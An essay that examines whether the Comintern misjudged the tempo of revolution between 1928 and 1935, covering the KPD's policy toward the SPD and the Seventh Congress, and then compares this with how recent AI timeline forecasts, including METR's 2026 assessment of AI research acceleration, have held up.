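On 1 April the ECCI's presidium declared that the KPD's policy before and during Hitler's takeover had been "completely correct". It blamed the defeat on the SPD, which it said had split the working class and prevented a general strike. It also said the KPD could not have launched an insurrection, because the conditions for one existed "only in embryo form".

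This last point fitted badly with the earlier forecasts. Only seven months before, the ECCI had found that a revolutionary crisis was maturing at an accelerated pace in Germany. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a crisis can grow before conditions are ready for an insurrection. But if conditions were still so undeveloped, the KPD had much less reason to reject allies while it waited.

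The presidium's next forecast was no more cautious. It claimed that Hitler's dictatorship was speeding up the revolution by destroying workers' faith in democracy and freeing them from the SPD. It also said there was no prospect of a serious fall in unemployment. Registered unemployment fell by more than two million within a year, though public work schemes and changes in how officials counted people explain part of the fall.

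The KPD expelled some members who demanded a policy change after Hitler became chancellor. Fritz Heckert, who reported on Germany to the presidium, wrote that blaming the KPD for Hitler's rise was an attack on Stalin and on the ECCI's decisions. That made it dangerous for members to ask whether the policy had contributed to the defeat.

### Could a joint left have stopped Hitler?

Many people have argued that the KPD and SPD could have stopped Hitler if they had worked together. Their shares of the vote in national parliamentary elections are a natural place to start:

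| Party | May 1928 | September 1930 | July 1932 | November 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPD | 10.6% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 16.9% |
| SPD | 29.8% | 24.5% | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| KPD and SPD combined | 40.4% | 37.6% | 35.9% | 37.3% |
| Nazis | 2.6% | 18.3% | 37.3% | 33.1% |

In November 1932 the Social Democrats and Communists together won about four percentage points more of the vote than the Nazis, but they were far from a majority. German law did not require the president to appoint the leader of the largest group. President Hindenburg had used emergency decrees to keep chancellors in office since 1930, and he appointed Hitler just after the Nazis had lost votes. A larger left-wing bloc would not by itself have prevented the appointment.

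The combined figures also come from elections in which the two parties were fighting each other. Some SPD voters might have left a party allied with communists, and some KPD voters might have stayed at home rather than support the republic. An alliance could also have attracted people who wanted an effective defence against the Nazis. The table cannot show whether an alliance would have gained or lost votes overall.

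Cooperation might have mattered more in parliament. The Nazis and KPD together held more than half the seats after both 1932 elections, so no government could win a majority without one of them. In November the KPD, the SPD and the Catholic parties together won about 52% of the vote. If the KPD had been willing to tolerate a government of the SPD and the Catholic parties, Hindenburg would have had a parliamentary alternative to Hitler. But all of these parties would have had to accept the arrangement, and Hindenburg would have had to choose it.

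The left could also have tried to stop Hitler outside parliament, as the general strike of 1920 had stopped a military coup. But a strike would have been much harder in 1933, because millions were out of work and might have replaced strikers, and Hitler had taken office legally, with the army and police on his side. McDermott and Agnew also stress that the two parties' supporters had grown apart. SPD members were more likely than communists to have jobs and better housing, and some socialist trade unionists protected their own jobs at the communists' expense.

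The SPD shares responsibility. Its leaders deeply distrusted the KPD and rarely showed much willingness to cooperate. They had tolerated Brüning's unpopular emergency decrees to keep Hitler out, and they helped re-elect President Hindenburg, who then appointed Hitler chancellor. The KPD was right that supporting the lesser evil was not a reliable defence.

The KPD's policy was still an unreasonable gamble. Joint action might have failed, but the KPD made it much harder to attempt, and in return gained a larger share of a left-wing vote that was not growing overall. The evidence indicates that the policy reduced the chance of stopping Hitler, but not how large that chance was.

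### Gains and losses

The KPD's growth is the best evidence in the policy's favour. Its share of the vote rose in every parliamentary election from 1928 to November 1932, and its membership rose from 130,000 to perhaps 360,000. The historian Dick Geary points out that its support peaked while it was using the language of social fascism. But German unemployment was also rising, and the party appealed strongly to the unemployed. Communists in Britain and France used the same language and lost support, which suggests that conditions in Germany explain much of the KPD's success.

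In Britain the National Minority Movement, through which communists and other left-wing workers had organised inside existing unions, suffered most. In 1926 it claimed 950,000 supporters, though McDermott and Agnew consider that an exaggeration. The communists then set up rival bodies and tried to lead strikes against the unions. In November 1932 Harry Pollitt, the British party's leader, put the movement's membership at 5,600. The party itself lost about three-quarters of its members between 1926 and 1930. Pollitt complained that comrades who could talk simply to English workers went to Moscow for training and came back "speaking a foreign language".

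French elections had two rounds, and the communists kept their candidates in the second even when a socialist had a better chance of winning. Many communist voters did not understand why the party would not stand aside. The party lost about a quarter of its vote between 1928 and 1932, while the socialists and the centre-left Radicals gained. Membership of the communist-led unions also kept falling, to about 300,000.

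Separate unions were easier to justify in the United States, where Lozovsky estimated that 90% of workers belonged to no union. American communists also did useful local work against unemployment, poverty and racial discrimination. In Britain, Wal Hannington's National Unemployed Workers' Movement had some success, and communists became influential in a few Welsh and Scottish mining and textile towns. These organisers won support by helping people with immediate problems, which they could have done without calling socialists fascists or expecting an early revolution. The American party nevertheless stayed tiny. The historian Fraser Ottanelli, whose work McDermott and Agnew discuss, blames its belief that the Depression would turn workers into revolutionaries, when hardship more often left them less able to act.

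## What did the Comintern admit in 1934–35, and was timing the real error?

After Hitler came to power, the Comintern took more than two years to replace the policy it had called "completely correct". Its leaders then changed their tactics far more than the forecast on which those tactics were based.

### From the Paris riots to the Seventh Congress

On 6 February 1934 far-right leagues fought the police near the French parliament, and about fifteen people died. Communist war veterans also marched against the government that evening, at their party's call. The prime minister resigned the next day. The country's largest trade union federation, which was close to the socialists, called a general strike against fascism for 12 February. The communist unions joined it, and in Paris the socialist and communist marches met and merged. That same week the Austrian government used artillery against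 socialist workers who had taken up arms.

French communist leaders moved more slowly than the marchers. Jacques Doriot, who had earlier withdrawn his proposals to work with the socialists, now called for a pact with them. In June the party expelled him for breaking discipline. On 27 July the party signed its own pact with the socialists. The two parties agreed to campaign together against fascist organisations and to stop attacking each other during the campaign.

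The Bulgarian communist Georgi Dimitrov was the main advocate in Moscow of a change of policy. The Nazis had tried him for setting fire to the German parliament, and his defence and acquittal had made him famous. In a letter of 1 July 1934 to Stalin and the Soviet Politburo, he asked whether it was right to call all social democrats social fascists, or to treat every socialist leader as a conscious traitor. He thought doing so had often cut communists off from socialist workers. He also doubted that Moscow could direct dozens of parties in every detail.

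The Comintern played down the change in public. That same week its journal, The Communist International (1934), argued that communists had repeatedly offered joint action since Hitler's victory, and cited the ECCI's manifesto of March 1933. But Wilhelm Florin, a KPD leader, later said his party had changed its policy only at the beginning of 1935.

Soviet diplomacy was changing too. The Soviet Union joined the League of Nations in September 1934 and signed a treaty of mutual assistance with France on 2 May 1935. Two weeks later Stalin publicly approved of France's military preparations, which French communists had been opposing. The British communist J. R. Campbell recalled at least a week of "hesitations and confusion" in the communist press after the treaty.

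The Comintern's seventh congress opened in Moscow on 25 July 1935. It told communists to seek local and national agreements with socialist parties and unions, and to merge small communist unions back into the large ones. It also endorsed the popular front, a wider alliance against fascism that would include peasants, office workers and intellectuals. In a political crisis, it allowed communists to join a government with other anti-fascist parties before any revolution.

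### What the congress conceded

The delegates adopted every resolution unanimously. They began their resolution on the ECCI, reprinted in Degras's *The Communist International*, by endorsing its political line and practical activity. They mainly criticized the national parties, which had been late in seeking joint action, had neglected the large trade unions, and had not understood why they should defend what remained of "bourgeois democracy", meaning political rights under capitalism. They faulted the ECCI only for being slow to give these parties political help. None of these criticisms concerned the forecast, and in the same resolution they declared that a political crisis "is maturing in a number of capitalist countries".

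Wilhelm Pieck, another KPD leader, presented the ECCI's report. According to The Communist International's *Abridged Proceedings Seventh World Congress* (1935), he claimed that events immediately after the 1928 congress had "confirmed our analysis". He also defended class against class, which he said had never ruled out joint action with socialists. In his view, the parties had applied a sound policy badly. German communists had called ordinary socialist workers "little Zörgiebels", after Berlin's police chief. Communists had often continued strikes after most strikers had gone back to work. The KPD had turned opposition groups inside the unions into separate unions, and other parties had copied this without asking whether it suited their own countries.

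Some of this was a reversal, though Pieck did not present it as one. He criticised the KPD for calling Brüning's government a fascist dictatorship while underrating Hitler's movement. Two years earlier, the ECCI's presidium had found nothing wrong with the KPD's policy.

One of Pieck's examples also undermined his claim that the parties were to blame. In early 1929, an international communist conference on strikes in Strasbourg had ruled that workers should reject anyone connected with social democracy for strike committees, saying they were strike-breakers. Pieck now thought the conference had gone too far, but a party that kept socialists off its strike committees had been following instructions.

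Campbell raised this problem in the debate. In the text of his speech in The Communist International (1935), he asked whether the ECCI could really say that "the entire responsibility" rested on the individual parties. He said that two years after Strasbourg, the ECCI was still imposing that resolution on British communists as correct in every detail. He also found it hard to say that joint action had been an important part of the discussions at the ECCI plenum of September 1932, which met after the KPD's first approaches to the SPD that summer and a few months before Hitler took power. He wanted the ECCI to examine its own work as objectively as it examined everyone else's.

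Pieck welcomed the criticism but thought some of it was mistaken. He said that the ECCI shared responsibility with the parties, which had not always supported it properly. Its plenums had warned against sectarianism in union work, though the ECCI had perhaps not always acted promptly or firmly enough. He denied that it had forced the Strasbourg resolution on the British.

Campbell agreed that the decisions of the past seven years were "as a whole correct", and he refused to have anything to do with "Trotskyist and Brandlerist suggestions" that communists could have sought agreements with socialist leaders before 1933. (Heinrich Brandler was a former KPD leader whom the party had expelled.) Delegates could therefore ask whether the change had come late, but nobody defended the people who had called for it in time.

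### Admissions about speed

Dimitrov made the clearest admission about tempo in the congress's main report on 2 August. He told the delegates that sectarianism showed itself particularly in "overestimating the speed at which [the masses] are abandoning the positions of reformism". He added that communists had underestimated the ties between workers and their existing organisations. Communists had treated workers who stayed loyal to these organisations as harshly as they treated the leaders.

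He had good evidence for this from the trade unions. Most of the socialist-led unions had grown again after some losses early in the slump, because workers facing wage cuts wanted a union's protection, even if that union had resisted weakly. Yet Communists had kept saying that workers were deserting these unions. KPD newspapers had written that the party should put 90% of its forces into union work, but at the end of 1932 only about 10% of its members belonged to the socialist-led unions.

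Palmiro Togliatti, an Italian leader who wrote under the name Ercoli, made a similar admission in an article published during the congress. He wrote that communists had "in many cases" overrated particular successes and concluded too quickly that they had beaten the socialists. He linked this to their mistakes about fascism, whose strength they had also misjudged. The link is plausible, because communists who thought the SPD was finished had less reason to worry about how a divided working class would respond to a Nazi attack.

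The French party leader Maurice Thorez was perhaps the most realistic. He told the congress that Soviet power could not be his party's immediate goal because only a small minority of French people shared the party's convictions.

But Dimitrov ruled out a more general admission. In his closing speech he said the leaders had removed high-sounding phrases about the prospects of revolution from the reports and resolutions because they wanted communists to stop using such phrases as a substitute for work and to stop holding futile disputes about the outlook. He denied that the leaders had "any ground for appraising the tempo of revolutionary development less optimistically". Other speakers were still making bold forecasts. Marxists Internet Archive's *Speeches at the Seventh Congress of the Communist International* lists a Daily Worker report of 8 August on a speech by Rajani Palme Dutt, a leading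 British communist, headlined "Fascism a Sign of Nearing Revolutionary Crisis, Says Dutt".

The journal's editorial on the congress even described the communists' main error as the opposite one, underestimating "the political maturity of the masses". This is compatible with Dimitrov's remarks, since workers might have been ready to fight for their wages while still trusting the socialists. But someone who read only the editorial would have concluded that the parties had been too cautious about the workers.

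On each question of speed, the position in 1935 was roughly this:

| Question | Position in 1935 |
|---|---|
| Was capitalism still in crisis? | Yes. The congress held that it had not overcome the depression, despite rising output in some countries. |
| Was revolution approaching? | Yes, and Dimitrov saw no reason for less optimism. |
| Were workers leaving the socialists? | Yes, but more slowly than communists had assumed (Dimitrov, Togliatti). |
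| Would fascist governments fall soon? | They were insecure, but the congress warned against expecting them to collapse on their own. |

The Comintern therefore conceded only a limited error of tempo. Its leaders admitted misjudging one part of the response tempo, the speed at which workers were abandoning the socialists. They did not withdraw their account of the economic crisis or their belief that revolution was approaching. They blamed the misjudgement on sectarian habits in the parties, although the ECCI itself had predicted in 1929 that workers would desert the socialists.

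The leaders also defended the old forecast by comparing it with a worse one. In December 1934, The Communist International (1934) recalled that social democrats had expected long years of prosperity and a peaceful growth of democracy into socialism, and the editorial of August 1935 made the same comparison. Communists had been closer to the truth about the economy, but their tactics depended on what workers would do, and the comparison was no help in judging that.

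These statements are a poor guide to what the leaders privately believed. Dimitrov told the congress that hunting for imaginary deviations did intolerable harm, and that communists should not treat every doubt as a deviation, but in the same speech he threatened "Bolshevik discipline" against anyone who formed a faction. A delegate who thought the 1928 forecast had been wrong had little reason to say so.

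### Rival explanations

If the Comintern kept its forecast in 1935 but changed its tactics, the forecast cannot fully explain the earlier tactics. Historians have proposed several other explanations.

Degras attributes the turn of 1928 mainly to the struggle inside the Soviet party. A harder line abroad made Bukharin's supporters in other parties look like opportunists. This explanation fits the purges of 1929 well, but the beginning and end of the policy less well. Bukharin himself supported class against class in Britain and France in early 1928. He had surrendered to Stalin by the end of 1929, yet the policy continued for more than four years after that.

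The struggle may still help explain why it lasted. By 1931 the best-known communist supporters of joint action with the SPD were Trotsky and Brandler. A leader who adopted their proposal would have seemed to admit that the party was wrong to expel them. Campbell took care to distance himself from both men, which suggests that this was still a problem in 1935.

Soviet foreign policy may also explain the change of line. In *The Comintern*, McDermott and Agnew (1996) argue that the main impulse for such changes came from Moscow, though they also give weight to conditions in each country. Soviet leaders distrusted the pro-Western SPD, and in 1935 they wanted French support against Germany. At the congress Manuilsky said that some major capitalist governments were not interested in war for the time being, and that their motives were of secondary importance. A few years earlier the Comintern had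 expected all the capitalist powers to join an attack on the Soviet Union.

The French communists signed their pact with the socialists nine months before the Franco-Soviet treaty, so the treaty did not cause it. But Soviet and French diplomats were already discussing security in mid-1934, so foreign policy may still have influenced the pact. Britain is harder to explain this way, because British communists still denounced the Labour government after it restored diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union in 1929. Foreign policy can explain those attacks only in combination with the Comintern's habit of giving every party the same line.

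Communists also had bad memories of earlier alliances. In 1923 they joined a socialist-led government in the German state of Saxony, which the army soon removed. Dimitrov was still citing their time in that government in 1935 as the classic example of how revolutionaries should not behave in office. In 1926 British union leaders called off the general strike after nine days. The next year Chiang Kai-shek, whose nationalist party Chinese communists had joined on Moscow's advice, turned on them and had thousands killed. A communist could conclude from these events that alliances were dangerous without believing that revolution was near. But the events could equally support more careful alliances. Trotsky, who had criticised both the British and the Chinese arrangements, took that view.

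The socialists' hostility was also real. Togliatti wrote that before 1933 their parties had generally refused joint action. Dimitrov complained that union leaders in Britain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Sweden had issued circulars in 1933 calling for communists to be expelled. The socialists' Second International rejected the ECCI's proposals of March 1933, October 1934 and April 1935. But the Comintern could still pursue agreements in 1935 despite these refusals, so earlier refusals had not forced it to stop trying. Togliatti now criticised communists who sent socialist leaders an ultimatum, recorded the rejection and thought they had done enough. He wanted communists to make concessions on secondary points, since they were weaker than the socialists in most countries.

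Anger among the unemployed explains fairly well why ordinary KPD members, most of whom had lost their jobs, accepted the policy. But the Comintern adopted the policy before mass unemployment reached Germany, and applied it in countries where the unemployed had no grievance against a socialist police chief. The Berlin communists' proposal of June 1932 also shows that anger did not always rule out cooperation.

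The forecast's influence is easiest to see in the unions. Building new unions made sense if workers were about to leave the socialist-led ones. In several countries they stayed, and the new unions cut communists off from the people they wanted to persuade. The united front from below depended on the same forecast.

The forecast of imminent revolution explains less about the doctrine of social fascism. Stalin put forward his version in 1924, when the Comintern was starting to accept that capitalism had stabilised, so he did not need the forecast to reach it.

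### Trotsky and the popular front

Trotsky's writings on Germany help test whether timing was the real error, because he thought there was at least as little time as the Comintern did. He was in exile in Turkey with a small international following. In November 1931, in *Germany, the Key to the International Situation*, he argued that the German crisis would soon end in either revolution or counter-revolution. The next month, in *For a Workers' United Front Against Fascism*, he told communist workers that they had "very little time left" and concluded that they had to fight alongside the SPD.

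He wanted the two parties to agree on practical matters, such as how to defend workers' meetings and buildings against Nazi attacks, without merging or sharing a programme. Each would remain free to criticise the other. He summed this up as "March separately, but strike together". He would have accepted such an agreement even with Gustav Noske, the SPD politician who had directed the troops against the Berlin rising of 1919.

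Trotsky argued for dealing with the more immediate danger first, without accepting the slower one. He imagined having two enemies, one who gave him small daily doses of poison and another who was about to shoot him. He would first knock the gun from the second enemy's hand, which would also give him a chance to deal with the poisoner.

Trotsky had a precedent for joint defence from August 1917, when General Lavr Kornilov marched on the Russian capital. The Bolsheviks helped defend Alexander Kerensky's government, although it had been imprisoning them, and overthrew it about two months later. Trotsky expected joint defence in Germany to strengthen the communists in the same way, because SPD members would see who was willing to fight and some would change sides. So he shared the Comintern's aim of winning workers away from the SPD and its sense that a decisive struggle was close.

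Remmele and Trotsky differed over how long a Nazi government would last. In October 1931 Remmele told the German parliament that the Nazis would exhaust themselves faster than any other government. Trotsky expected a long Nazi dictatorship and thought that communists would have no second chance for many years, so he saw a short deadline as a reason to find allies at once.

Trotsky is only one case, and he differed from the ECCI in other ways. He had no Soviet state to protect, and he stood to gain politically if Stalin's policy failed. His example shows that a person could believe the crisis was urgent and still want an alliance, but not how much urgency influenced communists who already hated the SPD.

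Brandler's group is a second comparison. Its members doubted the Comintern's claim that German workers were moving towards revolution, and thought the workers were mainly on the defensive. They also wanted joint action, and called on workers in the unions to make their leaders fight. Trotsky and Brandler disagreed about much else, including how close revolution was, but in 1931 and 1932 both treated the Nazis as the immediate danger. That shared view seems to have shaped their advice more than how soon they expected revolution.

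Communists who all thought time was short arrived at three different policies. In 1929 the ECCI used an approaching crisis to justify fighting the socialists harder, but six years later, at the seventh congress, Dimitrov used one to justify a popular front that could govern with them. He argued that joining anti-fascist governments was a question of "great urgency and importance" because a political crisis was maturing in many countries, and he said of trade union unity that "Time does not wait". Trotsky also thought time was short, but he rejected the popular front because he thought an alliance with liberal parties would hold the workers back.

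France gives some idea of how much the choice of policy mattered. The communists did far better in 1936, when they were allied with the socialists, than in 1932, when they had opposed them. They won about 1.5 million votes, nearly twice as many as before, and their seats rose from about ten to 72. The popular front won a majority. Communist leaders had not announced a slower forecast between the two elections. However, fear of fascism had grown since 1932, and under the alliance socialist and liberal voters supported communist candidates in the second round, which helps explain the number of seats.

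For urgency to lead to attacks on the SPD, communists also had to believe that the socialists were the main obstacle, that socialist workers would soon abandon their leaders, and that the KPD could recover from a Nazi victory. The first belief was a judgement about who the enemy was, and the second was a mistake about tempo. The third was partly about tempo, since it assumed that Hitler would fall quickly, but it was also about how much a dictatorship could destroy in a short time.

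A mistaken belief would have done less damage in an organisation that corrected itself. Manuilsky touched on this after the congress, when he admitted to party activists from Moscow and Leningrad that the Comintern had drafted resolutions with little attention to whether anyone could carry them out, and had repeated them in identical terms after conditions changed. When communists working under fascist governments failed to achieve what Moscow wanted, the leaders had preferred to blame every such failure on those communists for not carrying out their instructions.

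## Are short AI timelines overstated?

The Comintern's 1928 forecast had no dates, which made it hard to test. AI forecasters usually give dates, and some publish each revision with their reasons. Anyone can therefore check how accurate the forecasts have been so far, although the most important ones concern events that have not happened yet.

### One group's forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a small research group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who has the best all-time record in a forecasting contest run by the think tank RAND. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells the story of a fictional company whose AI takes over the company's research and becomes superintelligent during 2027.

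Many readers took this as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. In a note added that November, the authors explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. It falls later than the most likely year because AGI might take decades but cannot arrive in the past.

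The group forecasts three main milestones:

- An **automated coder** is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** is AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers at all, over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- A **top-expert-dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. This is what the group means by AGI.

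AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of the two men's AGI medians up to January 2026. The last row below applies the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in April.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2028 | 2031 |
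| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In January 2025 Kokotajlo's median was still 2027, so it moved back by more than three years in one year. When a forecast date moves back faster than time passes, it suggests that the forecaster had been overstating the tempo. He said at the time that events were going somewhat slower than the scenario. Newspapers then exaggerated the shift by comparing the old most likely year with the new median. The group objected, but admitted that it had not reported its medians very prominently.

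Forecasts moved earlier again in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update relied mainly on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from five and a half months to four, largely because of new measurements. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, a personal judgement he made because a new Claude model had impressed him.

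The group's views changed little in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives median dates for an automated coder of January 2030 for Lifland, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for Halstead, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

They also added a simple way to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. Suppose AI makes programmers *u* times as fast, and that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that *u* was 2 in August 2026, that *u* − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a *u* of 20. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If *u* was only 1.2 in August 2026, the date slips by only a year, to about May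 2029. If *u* was 2 but each doubling takes ten months, the date becomes early 2030.

The result therefore depends heavily on the doubling time, and the evidence for the doubling time came largely from surveys of staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their estimates of their own speed-up had risen from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Lifland and colleagues replied that staff who always exaggerate by the same proportion would not distort the trend. That is right, but staff might exaggerate more as they get more excited about the tools.

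### What changed in November 2026

On 10 November all the group's forecasters said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

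The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which had come out five days earlier. METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining whether Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They took no payment from Anthropic.

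METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of its evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

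Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains the public version of this index, found that the best score had already begun rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. METR's doubling therefore adds to an earlier near-doubling in the rate of progress.

METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The cause matters for forecasts because a company that speeds up by hiring may soon run out of people to hire, but if AI speeds up the work of making better AI, each improvement can help produce the next.

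Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. They concluded that the model was wrong and started looking for the reason. A gap that large can also mean the measurement is wrong, but they had several other reasons to think progress was fast, including Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated.

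They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending Anthropic's automation figures gave late 2027, and extending what staff said about their own speed-up gave mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since they mostly use data from one company. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain some errors.

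Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explained why doubling the pace takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the total to double.
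2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up software by some factor means speeding up labour by the square of that factor, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may need to be about ten.

Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. This is weak confirmation, because Cotra's figure is very uncertain and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. The author added that they would radically shorten their timelines if they believed it.

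### How earlier forecasts turned out

The November announcement shows that some well-informed people changed their minds. But nobody has built a superhuman AI researcher, so it is too early to score the forecast. Forecasts whose dates have passed, or whose predicted events have happened, are a better test of whether people tend to overstate how fast AI will progress.

Benjamin Todd, who wrote a much-criticised article in March 2025 arguing that AGI might well arrive by 2030, went back over 18 months of predictions, including his own. In Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, most of the misses were on the slow side:

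| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
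| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most on the first two tests, but his forecasts were still far too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, did worse than AI experts. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd reckons that someone who expected the advances they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

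He also found that most forecasters had rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. His own median forecast for revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may turn out too high.

*AI 2027* contains many dated predictions, so it can be scored too. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and in August the group put it at 70–90%. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. At 80% of the scenario's pace, the events it places in 2027 would run from about mid-2027 to late 2028. So *AI 2027* overstated the tempo, but most other forecasters understated it by more.

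These scores depend on which forecasts are chosen. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks the "loudest" public predictions. By August it had settled five and marked four of them wrong. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would soon write 90% of code. Five predictions chosen for being loud are a poor sample, but they fit Todd's finding that company leaders tend to predict dates that are too early. Some of the misses may have been wrong mainly about timing. Tom's Hardware reported that by mid-2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted.

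Prominent sceptics' predictions can be checked too. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked a 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% the next year. A company can prosper without AGI being near, so this is stronger evidence against Zitron's business judgement than for any AGI date.

### Reasons for doubt

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, and it disclosed how much was missing. But outsiders cannot check why METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration, or why it saw no bottlenecks. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so even readers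 who saw it might not be able to tell whether METR's conclusions are right.

The published evidence supports a wider range of answers, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how the scores are analysed. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In the first case, some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

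Public data point the same way. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. That would be a gain from a new technique rather than from AI speeding up its own development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is real, but he accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at released models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a continuing acceleration depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released.

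METR has repeatedly warned against self-reports. Respondents to a survey METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped. In another document from that month, METR (2026) judged that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided "little evidence" about the overall level of risk, partly because of its size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

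Experiments can underestimate the speed-up from AI. METR tried to measure it by having programmers do some tasks with AI and some without. By February 2026, many programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who remained probably gained less from AI than those who refused, so METR (2026) thought its results were unreliable and too low. The experiment had put the speed-up at between 1.04 and 1.2 times, while Anthropic's staff were reporting 4 times in April. The true figure probably lies between these estimates, which are far apart.

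Mowshowitz also thinks some people overreacted to METR's study. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He points out that when growth is exponential, small errors in the rate of acceleration produce large errors in the date. In his view, many people were reacting late to evidence they should have noticed months before. If so, the size of their revisions reflects errors in their earlier forecasts more than the strength of METR's evidence.

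In 2025 sceptics argued more broadly that there would be no AGI by 2030. They typically pointed out that AI did best on tests with clear answers, learned much less efficiently than people, and often failed on long or unfamiliar tasks. Results in mathematics have since weakened this argument. Todd, too, had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. But the argument still has some force outside mathematics, because much of METR's evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. A superhuman researcher would also have to be good at deciding which research project is worth a year's work, which is harder to test.

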